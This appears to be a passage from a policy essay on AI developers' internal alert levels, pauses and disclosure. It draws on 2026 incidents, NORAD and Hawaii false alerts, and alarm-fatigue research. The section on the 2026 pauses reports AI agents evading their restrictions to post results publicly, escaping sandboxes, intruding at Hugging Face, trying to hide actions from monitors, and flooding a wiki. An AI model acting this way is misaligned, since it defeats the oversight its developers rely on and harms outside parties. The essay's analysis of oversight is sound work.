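The more serious problem is that a board can change the rule. Ackerman's plan for the United States had a similar weakness, because a later majority could repeal the statute he proposed. But a repeal has to pass two chambers in public, while directors can amend an internal policy in one meeting and tell nobody. Anthropic has already rewritten its scaling policy. A developer could commit to telling an outside evaluator about every change to its restart rule, and to not applying any change to a level already in force. The directors could still break that commitment, but somebody outside the company would know.

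### The pauses of 2026

The table compares the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have made public since 20 July 2026. In every case the company itself decided when to resume, and neither company has named the person who approved a restart.

| What stopped | Stated condition for resuming | When it resumed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal access to a long-horizon model | None in advance | Several weeks before 20 July | 20 July, after access had returned |
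| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Harder research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks | 18 August, after the pause had ended |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | "More evidence of alignment" | 28 August | 18 August for the hold, 1 September for the restart |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | Stronger defences, with no published standard | 1 October | September for the pause, 23 October for the restart |
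| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | New containment and monitoring | By 31 August | 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | New monitoring, plus manual review for some | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | January at the earliest | By 24 November for the delay, 30 November for its length |

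OpenAI had built its long-horizon model to work by itself for very long periods, and a few staff were using it under monitoring. The model's persistence caused problems. OpenAI told it to post some results only on the internal chat service, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and published the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions and added the monitor described above, which looks at whole sequences of actions.

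OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gave no figures, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. The misses included attempts to get into other employees' computing sessions without a good reason, which another assessor might have rated higher. OpenAI also conceded that the model wouldn't necessarily try the same thing in a replay.

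This was a reasonable test, and restoring only limited access was a sensible intermediate step. But OpenAI hasn't shown that it decided beforehand how many misses it would accept, or how serious they could be. Without such a limit, a company can conclude that almost any improvement is enough. The lessons had also not protected the cyber evaluations. OpenAI published its account on the same day it linked a different set of agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

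**OpenAI's August pause.** Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared each workload individually. A significant number of workloads involving Astra stayed paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met a new security standard, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI published this exit criterion, at least in outline, while the work was still paused.

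The condition for the largest run was much looser. OpenAI wanted to run smaller experiments first and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. Starting small was wise, because smaller experiments produce evidence that a complete stop can't. But OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough. When it announced the pause, commenters asked what outsiders could check to confirm that the work was complete.

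On 1 September OpenAI reported that it had restarted the run four days earlier, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The same post included some evidence of alignment, which the requirements alone do not provide. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. The results are encouraging about Astra, but the larger runs that OpenAI had held back were for future versions of it, which could develop new behaviours in training.

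The pause was costly enough to make an early restart tempting. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. The closest public figure is an estimate of $4 million to $15 million from experts consulted by Fortune, which covers only the computing used to investigate the hack.

During its 11-day training pause after the escape of 20 September, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's summary that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This would be a fairly weak criterion for ending a pause, since a capable agent could also exploit a difficult route, and OpenAI published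 it three weeks after training resumed.

OpenAI gave its account in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Outside confirmation of those fixes would have been a good condition for resuming training.

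That pause is over. According to The Insider, training has continued since 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released two new models a week earlier.

**Anthropic's summer pauses.** After its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Before resuming, it moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation, searched recent transcripts for escapes, and installed a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. Outside testers had to commit to new practices, including confirming that every task can be solved, because agents facing impossible tasks are more likely to look for a way out of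 the test environment.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of the training, but some environments had to wait for a manual review and others for an improved monitor. These conditions are specific enough to tell staff what they are waiting for, although Anthropic didn't publish the criteria for passing the review.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company resumed testing before it had finished investigating. Waiting for a complete explanation of the models' behaviour might have taken months, and Anthropic would meanwhile have known less about what its new models could do. Resuming was defensible because the company now had several layers of containment instead of one, but it would have been easier to defend if Anthropic had written down in July which questions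 could still be open when testing resumed.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had probably paused some of its own training at the time, but the public didn't learn of that for another 12 days.

**Anthropic's delayed model.** Exame reported on 24 November that Anthropic had told Axios it had postponed some pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to strengthen safety. Six days later Amodei added that the delay affected the company's next model and would last at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident caused the delay and that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then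 had. UNN adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Setting a minimum period with a condition at the end is a good way to avoid lowering a level too soon, because meeting the standard early doesn't shorten the wait.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can see when the standard has been met. It also says that Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing of 26 October about a delay of more than a month, about four weeks before the company's statement to Axios appeared. The objection about the start date is now a little weaker because Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. They could check the date, but they would still need a written standard to check the decision against.

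Outsiders rarely heard of a pause in time to question the terms for restarting. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported consulting a government about when to resume training. The public knew about the hold on OpenAI's largest run ten days before it ended, long enough to have examined a precise condition for restarting. Anthropic's delay still has weeks to run, so the company could publish its standard for ending the delay before deciding whether it has met that standard.

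## False alarms, leaks and panic

Harmful agent runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a developer carries out a million runs in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. A second check of every flagged run confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

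| Stage | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| The monitor flags | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| The second check confirms | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

With the monitor alone, staff would receive about 5,095 flags in the month, or one every eight or nine minutes. If they spent on each flag the half hour that OpenAI's paging rule allows, three or four investigations would be open at any moment, nearly all of them into false alarms. With the second check, staff would receive about 186 flags, or six a day. Under the invented cost-loss table used earlier, a flag from the monitor alone, which has a 1.9% chance of being real, doesn't justify even Level 1. A flag that also passes the second check has a 46% chance of being real, which justifies Level 2.

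The second check also dismisses some real cases. The monitor alone misses 5 harmful runs, and the two together miss 14 or 15. The extra 9 or 10 are among the roughly 4,900 flags that the second check dismissed, or about one in 520. If staff read 500 dismissed flags a month, they would find about one harmful run on average. They would still miss the others, but over time they would learn how many the second check was dismissing. For the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, the developer should probably skip the second check and page someone on the first flag.

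The 46% depends on the questionable assumption that the second check's errors are independent of the monitor's. Both may be language models reading the same transcript, and both can misclassify an authorised hacking test as an attack. If the second check wrongly confirmed a fifth of the monitor's false flags instead of 2%, only about 8% of the confirmed flags would be real. In the worst case, it would confirm all of them, leaving the developer with about 5,000 false flags and at most 95 real ones, no better than with the monitor alone.

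A second check is more useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. If the first check is a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, the second could look at network traffic, which shows whether the agent reached an outside address, regardless of what it wrote about its intentions.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article from September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to get around a monitor. Her sources added that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small rate of misbehaviour produces a large number of incidents. In one set of tests, which Anthropic designed so that the model could finish the task only by escaping, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape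 in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

The models really did what the investigators recorded in most of these incidents, so most are not false flags like those in the table. But the count includes failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. A developer therefore has to establish first whether something happened and then whether it calls for a response. The total doesn't show whether a response is needed, and better monitoring by the companies would raise the total even if the models behaved no worse.

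The backlog is a more direct concern, because an alert level can't reflect flags that nobody has read. Mills quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as admitting that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, had to separate a possible nuclear attack from thousands of harmless signals. It did this through a series of conference calls, each bringing in more senior people than the last. After two false alerts in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the calls over 18 months.

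| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Duty officers dealt with almost seven routine calls a day and about two possible threats a week. Senior commanders joined a call for a threat assessment about once every four and a half months, and no president ever had to join one. Two of the four threat assessments concerned real objects, a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch. The other two came from faults inside the warning system. The Harvard Crimson gave slightly higher counts of 148 possible threats and five threat assessments.

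NORAD could filter out false alarms because it had two kinds of evidence. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a huge Soviet attack got into the live system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that within minutes officers had looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither showed an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that staff were sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. They might have found the same display more convincing during a crisis.

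On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, but data directly from the sensors showed no missiles, and within minutes the command posts all concluded that the warning was false. The cause was a faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment.

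NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD then changed the format so that line tests no longer looked like attack reports. An AI developer should make sure that one corrupted field can't turn its monitor's routine "still working" signal into an alert.

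The same night, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also required other actions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to leave, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. The officer had no separate way to tell everyone that the alarm was false, so he used a procedure that also launched an aircraft.

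Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A developer that replays an old incident to test its monitoring should disconnect the replay from the live paging system, or at least warn the people who would receive the page.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people had recognised the errors. They were less sure that the same people, distracted by false data, would have recognised a real attack that followed. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts. Five years later, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events still occurred.

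These numbers show that graded calls can keep false alarms away from the people at the top. They don't measure how often such a system would miss a real attack, because no attack occurred. AI developers can test for misses by planting harmful runs among the ordinary ones and counting how many of them reach a person.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after many false ones, is best documented in hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in 31 days, including an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined over 12,000 alarms for irregular heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

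Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video recordings in a children's hospital to test whether false alarms slow nurses' responses. The more alarms requiring no action a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so part of the delay may have come from how busy the nurses were. But it measured how nurses behaved, whereas a high number of false alarms doesn't by itself prove that they respond less. The concern is that a responder with 170 flags a day would slow down in the same way.

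AI developers could copy the way Boston Medical Center reduced alarms on its heart-monitoring wards. Staff removed many of the low-priority alarms that stopped by themselves and made the important ones sound until somebody dealt with them. Whalen and colleagues (2014) reported that audible alarms fell by 89%.

The evidence from tornado warnings is less consistent. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows in the area warned. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the recent local false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But people's beliefs about the local rate were unrelated to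 the actual rate, so it isn't clear how the false alarms could have affected their behavior.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four surveys of over 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The surveys relied on what people said they do, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which are harder to misreport. But areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons that a statistical model doesn't capture.

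Fatigue seems a greater risk for people who handle alarms all day than for people who hear one occasionally. At an AI developer, on-call responders are much like nurses, while the rest of the staff are closer to residents of a tornado-prone county. If that comparison holds, a developer should be strict about what may page someone at night but can be more willing to risk declaring a mild company-wide alert level unnecessarily, provided it tells staff afterwards why it raised the level.

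### Would anyone panic?

Executives sometimes worry that a warning will cause panic. Disaster researchers use the word more narrowly than most people do. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli described it as flight by people who have lost their self-control and stopped considering others. He thought it happened only under unusual conditions, when people believe they may soon be trapped, see no way to help themselves and feel alone.

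Later studies of fires, earthquakes and bombings have mostly found that panic is rare. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) collected accounts from people caught in the London bombings of July 2005 and found many more descriptions of strangers helping one another than of selfish behaviour. Survivors may leave out what they are ashamed of, but researchers have reached similar conclusions about many other disasters.

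Officials still use the word "panic" freely. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told everyone in the state that a ballistic missile was approaching. Nicole McGinnis of the US Federal Communications Commission testified to a Senate committee that the alert caused "widespread panic" (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, an analysis of social media messages, gives a different picture of the first period after the alert. People tried to make sense of it, passed it on and asked whether it was real. Many also expressed terror, and some told their families that they loved them. Such fear is a serious harm, but frightened people can still look for information. The study can't settle whether panic was widespread, because anyone running for shelter was probably not posting.

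People can overreact without panicking. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left the wider area, according to a survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They mostly left in an orderly way, after days of conflicting statements about how dangerous the plant was. Clearer information might have kept many of them at home.

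When officials expect panic, they tend to withhold information. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) argues that people in authority often fear a panic that is unlikely, and that they can cause alarm or overreact themselves. In March 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he was playing down the coronavirus because he didn't want to create a panic. Withholding information to prevent a panic that probably wouldn't happen gives the public less time to prepare.

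Panic is even less likely inside an AI company, because an engineer who hears that cyber evaluations have stopped isn't trapped and can ask a manager. The company should worry more about rumours, resignations, nervous investors and competitors who speed up.

In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman suggested, as a rough law, that the spread of a rumour depends on the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. Later research has supported this only in part, but it explains why a vague alert is a poor compromise. If an executive tells staff that the company is at a raised alert level but not what has changed, the subject is important and the evidence ambiguous. The company can't make the subject less important, so it has to be clearer about what has changed.

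An alert can also make staff consider leaving. *"Code Red" memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that senior employees had left OpenAI as it moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on the company's first reasoning model, wrote that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. He was objecting to the company's priorities, which had been shifting for some time, so the memo may have had little to do with his departure. A safety alert would redirect people in the same way, and they might also conclude that management had been careless.

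Investors and rivals would learn of an alert only if the company told them or someone leaked it.

### How fast "code red" got out

Altman declared OpenAI's "code red" in a memo to staff on Monday 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model. The Information, a technology news site, published details of the memo. Goldman (2025) was covering it for Fortune in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* before noon in New York the next day, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) had confirmed it with its own sources by that evening.

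The press reported details of the memo as well as the name of the alert. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality*, which followed the *Wall Street Journal*, the memo listed the projects that OpenAI would delay, including advertising and shopping agents, and required a daily call for the people improving ChatGPT. It also said that a new reasoning model would come out the following week. The *Journal*'s sources described a scale of yellow, orange and red for urgent problems. OpenAI had been at orange since October, which the *New York Times* had also reported, in November according to Gizmodo.

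OpenAI's smaller warnings stayed inside the company longer than its "code red" memo, which went to all staff. Few people had received the two employees' e-mails about weak monitoring, and the public learned of them only in late September 2026, from Frenkel and colleagues, more than two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Secrecy laws do not always prevent leaks either. The false attack warning of November 1979 quickly reached the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

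A safety alert might leak more slowly than a commercial one if staff believe publicity would help an attacker, or faster if they believe the public is in danger. One memo is too little evidence to tell which is more likely. A developer should still assume that an alert level requiring action from thousands of employees will be in the news within about a day.

A leaked alert message could reach people other than the press and the public. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about overly broad access to internal documents, and that these concerns had reached its executives and board. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of putting a recording device in a conference room used by executives. A message raising an alert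 level should therefore tell staff what to do without describing the flaw that prompted it. The few people who need the technical details can get them separately.

A leak also gives competitors information. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and three years later Google's progress led OpenAI to declare one too. These alerts were meant to make the companies move faster, and they did. A leaked safety pause could also make rivals move faster, since they would learn that a competitor had stopped but not whether their own systems had the same fault. OpenAI was also hoping to raise another $100 billion when the memo leaked, and potential investors could easily have read an unexplained alert as worse news than it was.

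OpenAI's use of the name could also confuse staff. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company used such declarations to focus effort on one topic (*OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Altman expected to make them once or twice a year and said that they had usually lasted six or eight weeks, according to Windows Central. At that rate, OpenAI would spend between 12% and 31% of each year at its top level, even if nobody was in danger. If its security team also used "red", an employee might mistake a security alert for a commercial problem, such as ChatGPT losing users.

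A developer could give its alert levels plain names, such as "cyber evaluations paused" or "extra security staff on call". People would know what a level required without looking it up, and the name would cause less excitement if it leaked. Similarly, while "code red" means a fire in many American hospitals, some hospitals now announce the emergency and its location in ordinary words because visitors and temporary staff don't know the codes.

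The company should also draft a public statement before it raises a level that many employees will see. The draft should explain what the level means and leave spaces for what has stopped, whether the company knows of any harm to outsiders, and when it will say more, so that someone can complete it in a few minutes. If the first public account comes from a partial leak, the company will spend its first day correcting guesses while dealing with the incident.

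### What went wrong in Hawaii

The alert in Hawaii began as a drill, according to the FCC's preliminary findings, which Wiley (2018) presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. At 8:05 a.m. a night-shift supervisor phoned the officers who had just come on duty and played a recording meant to simulate a warning from the military. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle contained the text of a live alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill". The other officers understood that it was an exercise, but the one at the alert terminal later said he had heard only the middle part. At 8:07 he chose the live template from a menu that also contained the test templates, and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

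The day-shift supervisor could have stopped him but thought the drill was for the departing shift and was elsewhere. The software also showed the same confirmation question for tests and real alerts.

After Hawaii's false alert, the FCC recommended that agencies stop using "this is not a drill" in drills (WLRN, *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert*, 2018). The night supervisor had wanted a surprise exercise at a difficult moment. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but only the timing and scenario should be a surprise, and participants should always be able to tell that it is an exercise. At an AI developer, test pages should therefore look different from real ones, come from a separate system and be unable to stop a live run.

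The agency's leaders knew almost at once that the alert was false, yet the correction over the same channels took 38 minutes.

| Time | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Sent the alert to phones, radio and television |
| 8:09 | Told the governor that it was false |
| 8:12 | Cancelled further transmission, which didn't send an all-clear |
| 8:20 | Posted a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | Met to discuss how to send a correction over the alert systems |
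| 8:30 | Called the federal emergency agency, which agreed within a minute of answering |
| 8:45 | Sent the correction |

Nobody had planned for a false alert, so the checklist had no step for sending a correction. Staff spent 18 minutes on calls and other messages before they met to discuss using the alert systems again. Once they reached a federal contact, they got agreement in under a minute, then took another 14 minutes to write and send the message. The governor couldn't share the correction on Twitter until 8:24 because he didn't know his password.

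The agency wrote a correction template afterwards and required two officers to approve every alert and test. A second signature would have prevented the mistake, since every other officer on duty knew it was a drill. But requiring one whenever someone raises an internal alert level would be a bad general rule, because an engineer working alone at night may be right and have nobody to sign. A developer could require a second signature only for stopping all runs and for messages to people outside the company.

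The correction to a false alarm needs its own template, and someone on duty must have the authority to send it without calling a meeting. It should go through the same channels as the alarm and reach the same people, including any outsiders the company has already called. It should name each duty it cancels, so that a team that has started restricting a model, for example, knows to stop.

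## Arguments for and against keeping a level unannounced

Even a developer that expects its alert levels to leak has to decide whether to announce them itself. The case for not announcing them has five premises:

- Early signals are often wrong.
- Staff raise a level sooner when doing so is not a public act.
- Earlier readiness reduces harm.
- Nobody outside the company needs the information yet to protect themselves.
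- Attackers could exploit an announcement.

If all five premises hold, the company should raise the level and tell only its staff for the time being. Most of the premises concern what the company gains by keeping quiet, but the one about outsiders claims that keeping quiet harms nobody. If that premise is false, the company may be harming others to protect itself, even if the rest of the argument is sound. The premise also includes the word "yet", so it may stop being true within a day.

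### How often early signals are wrong

This premise is the best supported. None of the possible missile threats that American duty officers handled in 1979 and early 1980 was an attack, and nearly all the monitor's flags in the invented example were false. OpenAI's three security alerts of June and July 2026 were all correct, but the public knows about them only because of what followed, so they are a poor guide to how often such alerts are right.

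A warning that is probably wrong can still be useful if the precaution costs little compared with the loss it might prevent. Suppose an outside company could replace its passwords and access keys at a cost of 1 unit, and would avoid a loss of 100 units if an agent was trying to get in. Under the cost-loss rule, the company should replace them whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. If a flag has a 1.9% chance of being real, replacing them has an expected net gain of 0.9 units. But the flag has to concern that company in particular, and an outsider who received 170 flags a day would soon stop reading them.

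A company can also announce a suspicion and say that it is unconfirmed, as OpenAI did in August in its first statement about Astra's cyber capabilities. Somebody has usually checked the signal by the time a company raises a level. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders already knew what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered, and keeping the signal private did not correct that mistake.

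### Whether staff act sooner in private

One argument for keeping a level unannounced is that a developer will raise it sooner if it doesn't have to tell the public. This fits what happened with Ebola, which WHO graded internally months before publicly declaring an emergency. But the grade and the declaration had different criteria, so the gap doesn't show that WHO would have graded the outbreak later if the grade had been public.

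Aviation offers better evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator started the scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later, because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Pilots have since sent in well over a million reports. However, those who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty for it, so confidentiality isn't their only reason to report.

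OpenAI's warnings in May and June are evidence against the premise, because they were entirely private and the work continued anyway. Privacy removes one reason to hesitate but leaves others, such as a release schedule. It may even remove a reason to act, because people who expect outsiders to read the record want it to show that they acted. On balance, the premise is plausible and has some indirect support.

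Whether raising a level earlier reduces harm depends on what the level requires. The missed chance of 27 June is some evidence that earlier pauses would reduce harm. For milder levels, the claim is plausible but has little evidence behind it. For example, putting an extra person on call doesn't prevent harm if that person advises that the run can continue.

### SolarWinds and the score that leads to disclosure

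If a label leads to disclosure, people may choose it with that in mind. The usual example is SolarWinds, a Texas software company. Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in one of its products and used it to break into American government agencies and companies in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its head of information security in October 2023.

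Under SolarWinds' incident response plan, staff scored each incident by severity and referred those that scored high enough to senior executives, who would consider whether to disclose them. The SEC alleged that in 2020 staff scored two attacks on customers too low and so did not refer either to the executives.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He held that a company can have an adequate system for deciding what to disclose and still make mistakes in using it, so two wrong scores did not show that the system was defective. He let one set of fraud claims continue, over a statement on SolarWinds's website about its security practices, which the SEC said was false. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims and gave up the right to bring them again. SolarWinds paid no penalty, and no court decided whether its staff had scored the incidents wrongly.

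The case is therefore weak evidence that people score incidents low to avoid disclosure. Even if the scores were wrong, staff may not have understood what they were looking at, like OpenAI's responders on 27 June. But if Level 2 means a report to outsiders and Level 1 doesn't, someone who is unsure has an incentive to choose Level 1.

Disclosure rules can also make companies over-report. Since December 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Some companies began filing under this rule before they had decided whether an incident was material, apparently to be safe. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to report such incidents under a different part of the form.

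A developer could weaken both incentives by having the responder choose the level based on what staff need to do and having someone else who knows the same facts decide whom to tell.

### Who outside could use the information

The claim that nobody outside the company needs the information is the hardest one for a developer to check. A company will often conclude that outsiders are not in danger without having looked. On 27 June, nobody at OpenAI could have named an outside organisation that needed a warning. From 11 July, Hugging Face urgently needed one, but nobody at OpenAI knew that.

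The premise also failed in a less serious case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September, a day after the researchers published, that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. With an early warning, people who run similar sites could have restricted who may edit them.

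The outsiders who could benefit from disclosure include other developers. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI argued that examples of misalignment may help other companies find problems that will appear as their own systems improve. If so, a developer that doesn't disclose that its agents left a test environment withholds information its competitors could use, even when there is no identifiable victim.

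Most members of the public can usually do nothing with the news that an AI company has put more engineers on call, but a few specific organisations sometimes can. Whoever raises a level could write down which outsiders might reduce their own losses if they knew, and how. The company should then review that list whenever it renews the level.

### Attackers, and Britain's two scales

Attackers could plausibly exploit an announcement. A statement that a particular service is compromised, or that the security team is overstretched, would interest a criminal or a foreign intelligence agency. In 2026 some intruders were also a company's own AI agents, which could read a public statement once they were online and might also find an internal one. But a company can announce a level without describing the flaw, and Britain has done something similar for twenty years.

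Britain kept its national terrorism threat level secret until August 2006. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a group of government analysts based at the security service MI5, lowered the level in May 2005, six weeks before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The press reported the reduction within two weeks of the bombings. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later found that the reduction had not been unreasonable given the intelligence available, but it asked for more openness about the system.

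The government has since published the threat level on a five-step scale from low to critical. It also has three response levels, normal, heightened and exceptional, for government buildings and other important sites. Each site has its own security measures for each response level, and the authorities keep those measures private so that terrorists don't learn what the authorities know or what they are doing about it.

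Publishing Britain's terrorism threat level doesn't seem to have stopped analysts from changing it. They raised it to critical on 10 August 2006, in the second week of the new system, and lowered it within days. They later reduced it from severe to substantial several times, whereas the American colour scale never went below yellow. There seems to be no public case of terrorists using the published level to time an attack, although this would be hard to detect.

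An AI developer could make the same split by announcing that it has stopped cyber evaluations while keeping private which controls failed and who is on duty. But publication would probably discourage a developer's staff from raising the level more than it discourages British analysts. The analysts publish a judgement about other people's intentions and can raise the level without embarrassing their employer, whereas a developer that raises its level because of its own agents is admitting a mistake.

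### Where the law ends the choice

A company can often keep a level from the public, but it must report some of the incidents behind it to a government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, sets out four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report:

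- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

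The developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer has released them.

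Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of these models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The Office could learn about a raised level this way, but only if the developer had assessed the danger as potentially catastrophic and mentioned the level in its summary.

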